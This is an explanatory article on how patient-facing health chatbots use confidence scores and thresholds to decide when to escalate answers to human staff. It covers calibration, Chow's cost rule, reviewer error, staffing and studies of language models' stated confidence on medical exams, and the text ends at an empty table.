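# Confidence thresholds and escalation to human staff in patient-facing health chatbots

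## What is a confidence threshold in a health chatbot meant to do?

A health chatbot is a program that answers patients' questions in ordinary language, by text message or inside a hospital's app. Most recent ones run on a language model, software that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. These models can give wrong answers that read exactly like right ones, so some operators attach a confidence score to each answer, an estimate of how likely it is to be right. If the score is below a set value, called the confidence threshold, the answer goes to a nurse, doctor or clerk for review instead of straight to the patient. This handover is usually called escalation.

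Health chatbots use a confidence threshold because they can receive more questions than staff have time to read carefully. The threshold is meant to focus staff time on the answers most likely to be wrong. PROMPTS, for example, is a free text-message service that the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. It began with a single helpdesk agent who answered up to 100 questions a day, according to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, which supplies the infrastructure. MIT Solve, a programme that backs social ventures, now puts the traffic at more than 15,000 questions a day.

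### Who runs these chatbots, and what patients ask

Many of the operators are hospitals. Community Health Network in Indianapolis, for example, has added an assistant named Emmie to its patient portal, made by the electronic health records supplier Epic. Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart* gives two typical uses, which illustrate the main division in what patients ask, between medical and administrative questions. One patient wants to know what a test result means, which is a medical question. Another wants to schedule an annual physical, which is administrative, as are questions about insurance, bills, documents and opening hours.

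Hospitals differ widely in how much they let the software do. Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT has answered medical questions on its own since March 2026, while a tool at Vanderbilt University Medical Center helps patients word messages to their care team and gives no medical advice, according to TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is putting a voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina locations. Governments and charities also run such services. In South Africa, the non-profit Praekelt.org runs WhatsApp health helplines with the national government, according to IDinsight's *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa*.

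A confidence threshold can trigger escalation only if staff are available to take over, and consumer products such as ChatGPT Health usually have none. In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, Liu attributes the particular risks of direct-to-consumer systems to their lack of clinical oversight. Amazon's One Medical assistant is an exception because it can hand a user over to a human provider (Athni, 2026, *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*), but Amazon owns the clinics.

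### One message, step by step

Suppose a patient starts a new blood-pressure tablet and, three days later, asks her clinic's chatbot, "I get dizzy when I stand up, is that normal?"

The software first sorts the message by type. CataractBot, a WhatsApp service at an eye hospital in Bangalore, sorts messages into medical questions, logistical (administrative) questions and small talk. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...* that the category also determines who checks the answer. The operating doctor checks answers to medical questions, such as the dizziness message, and a patient coordinator checks answers to logistical ones.

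Next the model drafts an answer. CataractBot may use only a knowledge base that the hospital has put together, and if the answer isn't there, the patient receives a stock "I don't know". This is called abstention, and it need not involve a person. *A Conversational Agent Using Natural Language Processing for Postpartum Care* (Leitner, Cutri-French and colleagues, 2025) describes a texting programme that the University of Pennsylvania's hospital ran for new parents in 2020. When the software had no answer to a worry about a baby, it told the parent to call the baby's doctor. A parent who wanted the hospital's team to step in could text "TEXT ME". In the dizziness case, the clinic's documents do cover the tablet. The draft tells the patient that mild dizziness is common in the first days, that she should stand up slowly, and that she should call if she faints.

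The system then gives the draft answer a confidence score. The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is and use the number it writes, called its stated confidence. Other methods calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or from how closely several drafts of the same answer agree. If the score is 93% and the clinic has set its threshold at 90%, the answer goes out within seconds and nobody at the clinic sees it. If the score were 71%, the message would go to a nurse's queue, probably with the draft attached, and the patient would receive a note saying that someone will reply. The nurse could then approve the draft, correct it, replace it, or phone the patient.

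Staff can review answers after a chatbot sends them. CataractBot has no confidence threshold. It sends each answer immediately, marked "unverified", and then asks the doctor or coordinator whether the answer is accurate and complete. Every answer goes to a person for review, but patients can read some of them first.

First-hand accounts of a threshold in a live patient service are scarce, but Jacaranda's two directors gave one in an undated podcast interview with Dimagi, a company that makes software for health programmes. They said PROMPTS sent an automated reply when it was at least 90% confident of the intent, meaning what the woman was asking about (a headache, bleeding, food). The 90% did not measure whether the reply was right, so it was narrower than the definition at the start of this section. *AI-to-Human Escalation*, a guide by the vendor HelpSquad, gives the same kind of rule for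 health chatbots, which should escalate without attempting an answer when confidence in the intent falls below a set value.

The difference between identifying a message's topic and giving good advice about it is small when clinicians have written one fixed reply for each topic, since the main risk is picking the wrong topic. It matters a lot when a model composes a new answer each time, because the software can correctly identify a message as being about headaches and still give bad advice about them.

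Jacaranda Health's *How Our Messages Remain Equitable and Relevant for Mums at Scale* describes a follow-up text in PROMPTS that asks the mother whether the reply answered her question. If she answers "no", PROMPTS sends her to the helpdesk. This should catch replies that miss the point. But the mother does not already know the answer, so she is much less likely to flag a reply that is relevant but false. In one example from CataractBot's logs, someone sent the single word "Reports?", and the bot replied that the test reports had already gone to the surgical team. Sachdeva and colleagues class that reply as a hallucination, an invented statement, but a patient could not tell that from reading it.

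Confidence is also separate from urgency. A model may classify a message as heavy bleeding with very high confidence, and that is a reason to fetch a nurse. PROMPTS assigns each message an intent and a priority level, then either sends automated guidance or passes the message to a clinical agent (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*). A mother who asks whether she can drink tea and coffee, one of the questions in Jacaranda Health's *Helpdesk Stories*, can get an automatic answer, but one who reports a severe headache and blurred vision needs a person, even if the software classifies her message with high confidence. Operators can handle such cases with a red-flag rule, which escalates certain symptoms or topics regardless of the confidence score.

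### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two quite different senses, and discussions of medical chatbots often run them together.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If a chatbot gives 200 answers a score of 80% and 160 of them are right, the score is calibrated at that level. A perfectly calibrated score meets this condition everywhere: among answers scored p, a fraction p are right. The usual measure of how far a score falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one groups the answers by score, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

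ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a chatbot gives 600 answers a confidence score of 95%, and 570 of them are right. Accuracy is also 95%, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. Another 400 answers score 90%, but only 330 of them (82.5%) are right, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap weighted by the share of answers in each group, so a perfect score is zero. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03.

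Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

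A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for routing. If a chatbot assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly and the ECE is zero. But every right answer has the same score as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 90% or lower sends all 1,000 answers to patients, including the 100 errors, and any higher threshold sends all 1,000 to staff.

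Now take a score that puts 150 answers below the threshold, 60 of them wrong. The chatbot sends the other 850, and 40 of those are wrong. Three terms describe the outcome:

- Coverage, the share of messages that the chatbot answers without human review, is 85%.
- The share of errors caught, meaning the fraction of all wrong answers that fall below the threshold, is 60%.
- The 40 wrong answers that scored above the threshold and went out unreviewed are confident errors.

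The fair comparison is with a clinic that escalates 150 of its 1,000 answers at random. About 15 of those will be wrong, because a tenth of all answers are, which leaves about 85 errors among the 850 sent to patients.

| How the clinic picks answers for review | Escalated | Wrong among those escalated | Wrong among those sent | Error rate among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that always says 90%, threshold 90% | 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
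| Lottery | 150 | about 15 | about 85 of 850 | 10% |
| Score that discriminates | 150 | 60 | 40 of 850 | 4.7% |

The lottery lowers the number of errors that go out unreviewed from 100 to about 85, but only because fewer answers go out. An operator's report that staff caught some errors after escalation is therefore very weak evidence that the threshold works. The share of errors caught has to exceed the share of answers escalated. Here it is four times as high, with 60% of errors caught and 15% of answers escalated.

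Coverage alone is just as uninformative. For PROMPTS, the Dimagi interview gives an automated share of about 20%, Vatsa and colleagues give roughly 86%, and AWS gives 70%. These figures almost certainly don't all measure the same thing over the same period, and none of them shows how many of the automated answers were right.

The discriminating score need not be calibrated, either. Suppose it gives only two values, 99% for the 850 answers and 95% for the 150, with the threshold at 97%. Of the 850 answers, 95.3% are right, so 99% is only slightly too high. Of the 150, only 60% are right, so 95% is far too high. The ECE is about 0.084, compared with zero for the constant score. Yet this score, with an AUROC of 0.75, catches 60 errors, while the constant one catches none. Relabelling the two values as 95.3% and 60% would reduce the ECE to zero without changing which answers go to staff, as long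 as the threshold is moved to lie between them.

In *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, a survey of how researchers evaluate medical question-answering systems, Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) write that strong calibration helps by clearly indicating when human review is necessary. The constant score is a counterexample, because it is calibrated but doesn't show which answers need review. They seem to have in mind a model that expresses high confidence when it is right and doubt when it may be wrong, which requires discrimination as well as calibration.

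Calibration is still useful because it lets a clinic choose its threshold with an error rate in mind. If the scores are calibrated, about one in twenty answers scored 95% will be wrong. Without calibration, the clinic has to check a sample of real answers to find out how often answers with a given score are wrong.

### The two conditions

Wrong answers must score low, and the person who receives them must correct them. If either condition fails, the threshold does not protect anyone.

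The share of the 100 wrong answers kept from patients is the share the threshold catches multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer corrects. If the threshold catches 60 and the reviewer corrects them all, the other 40 still reach patients, because she never sees the errors the chatbot made with high confidence. If she corrects only half of the 60, 70 wrong answers reach patients. If she approves everything she sees, all 100 do, the same as with no threshold, and patients have waited longer for them.

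Her job is also harder than it looks. Of the 150 drafts in her queue, 90 are right and 60 are wrong. She has to find the wrong ones and leave the rest alone, but they all read equally well. After a run of good drafts, it is easy to start approving them without checking.

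## How is a threshold chosen, and what does it cost?

Developers used confidence thresholds long before chatbots could write their own answers. Older chatbots had a list of expected requests, each with sample phrasings and a fixed reply, and tried to match each message to one of them. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, Dialogflow, Google's tool for building such chatbots, compares each message with the sample phrasings, scores every possible match from 0.0 to 1.0, and accepts the best one if its score reaches the threshold. If no match scores high enough, the chatbot uses a fallback.

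Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff*, a guide to a widely used set of chatbot-building tools, describes a two-stage fallback that doesn't involve staff straight away. The chatbot first asks the customer to confirm its best guess at what they meant. If they say no, it asks them to rephrase, and if it guesses wrong again, it can hand them over to a person.

The default thresholds in these products are low. Google's Dialogflow CX uses 0.3, according to Google Cloud. Amazon Lex uses 0.4, according to AWS's *Build more effective conversations on Amazon Lex with confidence scores*, and Teneo's *Intent Classification* lists 0.45 for the company's software. The sample configuration in Rasa's guide uses 0.7, but the one in *Fallback Actions*, an older Rasa page, uses 0.3.

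Low default thresholds make some sense for matching messages to requests. The chatbot may compare each message with dozens of possible requests, so even the best match can have a low score. In one example in Teneo's documentation, the top score is 0.14 and the runner-up's is 0.11. A needless fallback also annoys people, and after a wrong match they often only have to try again.

As with PROMPTS, a high score means only that the software has probably identified the request. The stored reply may still be wrong, for instance if it contains a fasting rule the hospital dropped last year.

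A confidence score is hard to interpret even as a measure of how well a message matches an intent. AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*, a reference page for developers, calls Lex's scores relative rather than absolute, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of a correct match. The page also warns that scores may change as Amazon improves Lex. When Amazon added the scores to Lex, however, AWS (2020) described them as the likelihood of a certain intent.

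For this reason Rasa told developers in a blog post that no single threshold suits every chatbot. It ran the software on test messages not used in training, then plotted the scores of the correct and wrong matches. In practice the two groups overlap, so any threshold rejects some correct matches and accepts some wrong ones. In Rasa's example, 0.45 was a reasonable compromise, but a developer who cared more about accuracy might choose 0.75 or even 0.9.

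### What vendors recommend for health chatbots

Vendors of health chatbots often suggest a confidence threshold of about 0.7. Perihan (2023), in *How to Use AI Chatbots for Healthcare*, a guide on the vendor LiveChatAI's blog, recommends that the chatbot ask a clarifying question when its confidence is below 0.7 and hand over to a person when it is below 0.5. HelpSquad recommends starting with a threshold of 70% confidence in the user's intent. Neither cites a study in which 0.7 worked better than 0.6 or 0.9.

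Perihan does at least tell clinics to adjust the numbers after auditing 100 conversations, and to keep confident errors under 2%. The guide also suggests checking ten random answers with confidence above 0.8 each week, raising the threshold if more than one is wrong, and considering lowering it if none is. Ten answers are far too few for this. If 10% of the high-confidence answers were wrong, five times the guide's limit, a sample of ten would contain at most one error about 74% of the time. About 35% of the time it would contain none, and the clinic would consider lowering the threshold.

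Mike (2026), in *When Should AI Escalate to a Human?*, rejects any fixed percentage as a threshold. He is a co-founder of My AskAI, which sells customer-service software to online shops and software companies. He argues that thresholds made sense when older classifiers produced real probabilities. A language model's score, he says, is usually the model's rating of itself, so it changes with the model and the time of day. He gives no measurements of this. He also overstates how reliable the older classifiers' scores were, given what Amazon and Rasa told their own developers about them.

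His alternative is to ask whether the chatbot has the information it needs to answer, and then whether it should answer, given how serious a mistake would be. The second question is a good one, and a single percentage can't answer it. But his evidence is weak. One My AskAI customer, Edel Optics, raised the share of conversations its chatbot resolved from 25% to 79% after giving it access to order data. My AskAI counts a conversation as resolved if it never reached a person, so a shopper who believed a wrong answer and left would count as a success.

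All three companies have a commercial interest in their advice. LiveChatAI sells chatbots, HelpSquad sells the services of staff who take over from chatbots, and My AskAI's product has no threshold setting.

### Ways to route a message

The simplest design has one threshold. A three-band design adds a middle range in which the chatbot asks the patient a question. Cognigy, another maker of customer-service chatbots, builds this into its software for matching requests. By default, the chatbot proceeds if the score is above 0.4, asks something like "Did you mean to book a flight?" if it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and otherwise replies that it isn't sure what the person means. But if the developer hasn't written a confirmation question for a request, the software treats a score in the middle range as confirmed, which leaves a single threshold at 0.2.

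Amazon's version uses the gap between the scores of the two best matches. In an example from AWS's guide to confidence scores, a top match that scores 0.95 is probably correct if the next scores 0.65, but if the scores are 0.75 and 0.72, either match could be correct. In the second case, a bank's chatbot might ask whether the customer means her credit card or her checking account.

Asking the patient a question helps when her message is unclear. If she writes "Can I stop taking it before the scan?", the chatbot can ask which medicine she means. But if her message is clear and the model has the facts wrong, she can't supply the correct ones. For example, if she has named her blood thinner and the model has the wrong number of days for stopping it, the chatbot needs to ask a clinician.

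Operators can also set a different threshold for each topic, so that a question about parking needs less confidence than one about a dose. Dialogflow CX allows something close to this, since developers can set a separate threshold for each part of a conversation in each language. Topic thresholds only work if the software identifies the topic correctly, because a dose question filed under "pharmacy opening hours" gets the lower threshold.

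Some operators don't use a confidence score for certain topics. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) describes six ways to divide work between a chatbot and staff, using the example of a patient preparing for surgery. At one end, a person answers her questions and software checks the answers afterwards. At the other, the chatbot answers and managers audit a sample later. In some arrangements between these, the chatbot drafts a reply and a person approves it. The paper suggests an organisation could leave high-risk requests mainly to people and give simple, high-volume ones to the chatbot.

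Red-flag rules override the confidence score. HelpSquad's list includes chest pain, difficulty breathing, signs of a stroke, any mention of self-harm, and requests for opioids. The software has to check these rules before it applies the threshold, because otherwise it would already have sent a confident answer about chest pain.

### Chow's rule

None of these designs specifies which threshold a clinic should use. C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for choosing one in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. The rule weighs the harm of a mistake against the drawbacks of declining.

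Let p be the probability that a draft answer is right, W the cost of sending a wrong answer, and R the cost of having a person review the draft. Assume for now that the reviewer always gets it right. If the chatbot sends the draft, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If the chatbot escalates it, the cost is R. Sending is cheaper when

(1 − p) × W < R

Dividing by W and rearranging gives

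p > 1 − R/W

If a review costs R and a mistake costs W, the highest chance of error worth accepting without review is R/W. If a review costs at least as much as a mistake, no answer is worth reviewing.

If a review costs $5 and a wrong appointment time costs $50 in wasted travel and an empty slot, the threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 0.90. If a wrong dose costs $50,000 on average, counting the small chance of serious harm, the threshold is 1 − 5/50,000, or 0.9999. These dollar figures are made up, but any plausible figures would still give a higher threshold for doses than for appointment times.

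The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what cost of a mistake a threshold implies. A threshold of 0.7 is right only if a mistake costs about 3.3 times as much as a review, or roughly $17 if a review costs $5. That might be reasonable for questions about parking, but a clinic that uses 0.7 for questions about medicines is treating a wrong answer about a medicine as if it also cost $17.

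### When the threshold is too high to use

The dose threshold of 0.9999 is hard to apply because many language models, when prompted for a confidence level, give it in steps of five percentage points. Such a model can output 95% or 100% but nothing in between, so the clinic must either escalate every dose question or trust every answer marked 100%.

To trust dose answers that the model marks as 100%, the clinic would need to know that fewer than one in 10,000 of them is wrong. By the rule of three, if a sample of n answers contains no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The clinic would therefore have to check about 30,000 of these answers and find no mistakes. This would take just over two years if 40 patients a day asked about doses and the model marked every answer as 100%. For the appointment threshold of 0.90, about 30 error-free answers would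 be enough.

The sensible policy is to send all dose questions to staff, at least until there is far better evidence. Chow's rule gives the same result as a topic rule here, because no score the model can produce is high enough to let the chatbot answer.

Emergencies are different because R has to include the cost of the patient's wait as well as staff time. Even for an appointment question, if waiting costs the patient another $5, R doubles to $10 and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. For a man with chest pain, an hour in a queue could do more harm than almost any mistake the chatbot might make. Escalation alone is a poor response if no staff are free. It is better to send a fixed instruction to call an ambulance at once and alert staff at the same time.

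### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The derivation assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that a patient whose message goes to staff still gets a wrong answer with probability e. Escalation then costs R + eW, and sending is cheaper when

(1 − p) × W < R + eW

which gives

p > 1 − e − R/W

With e at 2%, the appointment threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and the dose threshold falls from 0.9999 to about 0.98. The burden of a review is so small compared with the harm of a wrong dose that the decision to escalate a dose question now depends almost entirely on whether the model or the reviewer makes fewer mistakes.

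This version fits a nurse who ignores the draft and writes her own answer, since her error rate doesn't depend on whether the draft was right. A nurse who checks drafts is different. Suppose she approves half of the wrong ones and never spoils a right one. Escalation then costs R plus half the expected cost of sending, so each review removes only half the risk:

p > 1 − R/(0.5 × W)

The appointment threshold drops to 0.80, but the dose threshold drops only from 0.9999 to 0.9998, because even a careless check is worth $5 if it has a 50% chance of stopping a $50,000 mistake. A clinic can't choose between dose thresholds of 0.98 and 0.9998 if it knows only that its nurse makes some errors. It also needs to know how her errors relate to the drafts she sees.

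### Learning to defer

The reviewer's error rate also varies with the question and with who is on duty. A system can be trained to account for this, an approach called "learning to defer". A simple threshold depends only on how likely the model is to be right, while a system that learns to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right on the same case. In Chow's rule, e then takes a different value for each message.

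Suppose a patient asks whether her insurance covers a scan, a mistake would cost $50, and the model is 80% likely to be right. If a triage nurse would get such questions wrong 25% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.25 − 0.10, or 0.65, and the chatbot should send its answer. If a billing clerk is available and would get them wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.88, and the question should go to the clerk.

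Training such a system requires many messages answered by both the model and the staff, with each answer marked right or wrong. Few clinics have this data. Meincke and Terwiesch describe a rollout that could produce it, in which staff answer every request at first and the organisation later tests the chatbot on the same requests.

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of deferral in medicine. Language models read written descriptions of lung nodules, small growths that appear on scans, and judged whether each was benign or malignant. The system kept the model's answer when the model was confident and passed the other cases to a second program trained on the scans themselves. The language model handled 76.5% of cases alone. Because the deferred cases went to software, the study provides little evidence about how a tired or busy nurse would do.

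### Choosing a threshold from real answers

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a clinic has only the chatbot's confidence score. If answers scored 0.95 are right just 85% of the time, a chatbot with a threshold of 0.90 will send them without review, at an expected cost of $7.50 each, which is more than the $5 cost of a review. Only testing can show how closely a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and it is safest to test on the clinic's own messages.

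One option is to correct the scores. Islam and colleagues used Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to a set of cases with known answers, to convert the model's stated confidence into a probability. They then compared a range of thresholds on the same set. They also proved that the gap in performance between a rule using imperfect probabilities and the best possible deferral rule is limited by how badly calibrated those probabilities are.

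The other option is to leave the scores alone and see what happens at each threshold. Suppose staff check 1,000 of the chatbot's draft answers about appointments and find 100 wrong. They can then work out what each threshold would have done:

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong among those sent | Error rate among those sent | Cost of reviews and mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
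| 0.80 | 95% | 70 of 950 | 7.4% | $3,750 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 40 of 850 | 4.7% | $2,750 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 15 of 650 | 2.3% | $2,500 |
| 0.98 | 40% | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | $3,200 |

These costs are based on $5 per review, $50 per mistake and a reviewer who catches every mistake. The cheapest threshold is 0.95, although Chow's rule gave 0.90 for appointments, because the chatbot is overconfident between those scores. Of the 200 answers that scored in that range, 25 were wrong. That is 87.5% accuracy, below the 90% needed to make skipping review worthwhile, so those answers should have gone to staff.

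The table also shows what it costs to catch each extra error. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 200 reviews and catches 25 more errors. That is eight reviews per error, or $40 to prevent a $50 mistake. Raising it again to 0.98 takes about 23 reviews per extra error, or $114, which is too much for appointments but would be well worth paying for doses.

### The risk-coverage curve

Plotting the error rate in the table against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, where risk means the error rate among the answers the chatbot sends. If the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones well, the curve falls steeply as coverage shrinks, because the first answers held back are mostly wrong. If the clinic held back answers at random, the curve would be flat.

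The curve lets researchers compare chatbots fairly, at the same coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first sends far fewer wrong answers and the second far more correct ones, but this doesn't show which model is better at abstaining when it would be wrong. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Researchers also summarise the whole curve by the area under it, where smaller is better, but a clinic that can review only 15% of answers should compare chatbots near 85% coverage.

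Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula that breaks down the risk. When a threshold decides which answers to hold back and doesn't change the answers themselves, it reduces to

risk = (error rate with no threshold ÷ coverage) − ((1 − coverage) ÷ coverage) × share of escalated answers that were wrong

At a threshold of 0.90, the chatbot escalates 150 answers, of which 60 (40%) are wrong. The formula gives 0.10 ÷ 0.85 − (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × 0.40, or 4.7%, as in the table.

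Reviewers see every escalated draft, so the clinic can learn from them how often those drafts are wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, it must also check some of the answers that went straight to patients. Suppose the chatbot escalates 15% of its drafts and 40% of those are wrong. The error rate among answers sent straight to patients is then 4.7% if the overall error rate is 10%, but 16.5% if the overall rate is 20%. The clinic can't distinguish these two cases from the escalated drafts alone, because reviewers find the same error rate in both.

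Clinics can adjust a threshold, which gives it a practical advantage over training the model itself to decline questions. Zhang and colleagues retrained a model that had been trained to abstain, using different rewards for abstaining, and found that the share of questions it answered barely changed. If two nurses are out with flu, a clinic can lower its threshold that morning to send fewer questions to staff, as long as it accepts the extra errors.

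### Staff time

Suppose a hospital's chatbot receives 2,000 messages a day and escalates 15% of them, or 300. If each takes four minutes to read, check and approve, staff spend 20 hours a day on reviews, which is two and a half people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. At $5 a review, this costs $1,500 a day.

If the pattern in the table held across all the hospital's messages, raising the threshold to 0.95 would escalate 35% of them. The work would grow to about 47 hours, almost six full shifts. Unreviewed errors would fall from 80 a day to 30.

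A few hard cases can also raise the four-minute average. If one escalation in ten needs a 15-minute phone call, total staff time rises from 20 hours to 25.5. Messages don't arrive evenly either. If 600 of the 2,000 arrive between eight and ten on a Monday morning, they produce 90 escalations, or six hours of work, and the hospital needs three people for those two hours or patients will wait.

Some topics come up so rarely that staff can review every question about them. If the hospital gets 40 dose questions a day, a pharmacist can review them all in less than three hours.

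Many clinics can't hire enough staff for the threshold they want, so they have to set it by the staff they have. A team with ten hours a day can review 150 of the 2,000 messages, or 7.5%. When topics differ in risk, the team should usually choose the messages with the highest expected cost rather than the lowest scores. The expected cost is (1 − p) × W, where p is the chance that the answer is right and W is the cost of a wrong answer. An appointment answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.4 × $50, or $20. A dose answer with a 99% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.01 × $50,000, or $500, so the pharmacist should review it first.

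## Does a model's stated confidence separate right from wrong medical answers?

Chow's rule and the expected cost of an answer both depend on p, the probability that the answer is right. The simplest way to estimate p is to ask the model that wrote the answer how confident it is. This takes one extra question and can be done with commercial models whose internal probabilities the clinic can't see. Most research on whether this method works in medicine uses exam questions because they come with an answer key.

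### How researchers ask

Researchers usually measure a model's stated confidence in two steps. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) first told each model that it was an experienced physician and asked it to answer a multiple-choice question and explain its choice. They then sent the question again with the model's answer attached and asked for a confidence score from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). In a patient-facing chatbot, the first step would produce the draft reply, and the patient wouldn't see the second.

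Other studies ask models for their confidence in different ways. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, had each model divide 100 points among the four answer options. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* describes asking for a score before the model answers, so the score is a forecast. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked for the answer and the score in a single reply.

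How a model is asked for its confidence may matter a good deal. Twenty of the models in Cacioli's study had also taken a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Their results on that test did not predict how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (the rank correlation was 0.00). The two tests used different questions, so the wording of the prompts is not the only possible cause. Still, a clinic that relies on a published result should at least use the prompt that produced it.

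### Six models and twenty specialties

Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a large public collection written at medical undergraduate level.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
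| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

A model's accuracy did not reliably predict its calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Within the GPT-5 family, the largest model had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), which fits a common finding that larger models are better calibrated.

GPT-5's ECE of 0.06 was higher than a single fixed confidence score would have produced. The model's accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so labeling every answer "91%" would have given an average ECE across specialties of about 0.03. The comparison isn't quite fair, because choosing that label requires knowing the model's accuracy. The label would also be useless for choosing answers to review, because it is the same for every answer.

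Calibration also varied by specialty. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of this is noise. With only 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would still have an ECE of about 0.024, because chance alone moves its accuracy by a couple of percentage points. The skin figure is not far above that, but the preventive medicine figure is.

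Boie and colleagues suggest that skin questions may be common in training data and have clear right answers, whereas preventive medicine depends more on context. They did not test this or control for how hard the questions were. Whatever the cause, a clinic that sets one threshold from pooled results will trust the model too much in some subjects. A stated confidence of 90% may not mean the same accuracy on a question about vaccination as on one about a rash.

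### What an ECE of 0.10 does and doesn't imply

Expected calibration error (ECE) counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so a model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and is always right has an ECE of 0.10. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions.

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave a small model, gpt-4.1-nano, invented cases in which it had to choose between probable Alzheimer-type decline and depression. It got only seven of the 108 cases that had a right answer wrong, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on them was 0.151 because its average confidence, 78%, was far below its accuracy, 93.5%.

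The claim is closer to the truth for a model that is overconfident at every level. With an ECE of 0.10, such a model's average confidence is ten points above its accuracy. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, accuracy can't exceed 90%, and at least one answer in ten is wrong. But the model need not be confident in its wrong answers. Suppose it gives 500 answers at 100% confidence and gets them all right, then gives another 500 at 60% and gets 200 right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.10. All 300 errors have a confidence of 60%, so a 90% threshold catches them.

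A clinic has to raise the threshold below which its chatbot abstains to reduce confidently wrong answers, and doing so also withholds more correct ones. In a second statement in their paper, Boie and colleagues describe this trade-off but reverse the direction. They write that lowering the threshold has these effects, when it lets more answers through, including wrong ones.

### Scores for right and wrong answers

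For routing, the important comparison is between the confidence scores of right and wrong answers. Omar and colleagues compared these scores for 12 models on 1,965 questions in five specialties. Only 655 of the questions were originals from licensing examinations, and the rest were two rewordings of each.

The models averaged 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o did better than most, with 64.4% confidence when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap in the results table, at 5.9 points. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

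Even with a gap of five or six points in average confidence, a threshold separates right from wrong answers poorly. GPT-4o's scores had standard deviations of about 14 points for wrong answers and 16 for right ones. Two bell curves with those averages and standard deviations overlap so much that the AUROC would be only about 0.60.

Stated confidence was a misleading way to compare models. GPT-3.5 answered 49% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 82%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 74% correctly with an average confidence of 70%. Across models and specialties, higher confidence on correct answers went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.40).

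### A nursing examination treated as a threshold

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025) published counts in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* that can be used to calculate the effect of a confidence threshold. In March 2025, they gave four systems 237 multiple-choice questions, asked them to explain each option before choosing, and then asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10. One system, Sider Fusion, is a browser extension that chooses among several companies' models.

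Xu and colleagues counted scores of 8 or more as high confidence. Suppose a clinic had used the same line as its threshold and sent everything below 8 to a nurse:

| System | Answers escalated | Errors caught | Share of errors caught | Error rate with no threshold | Error rate among answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
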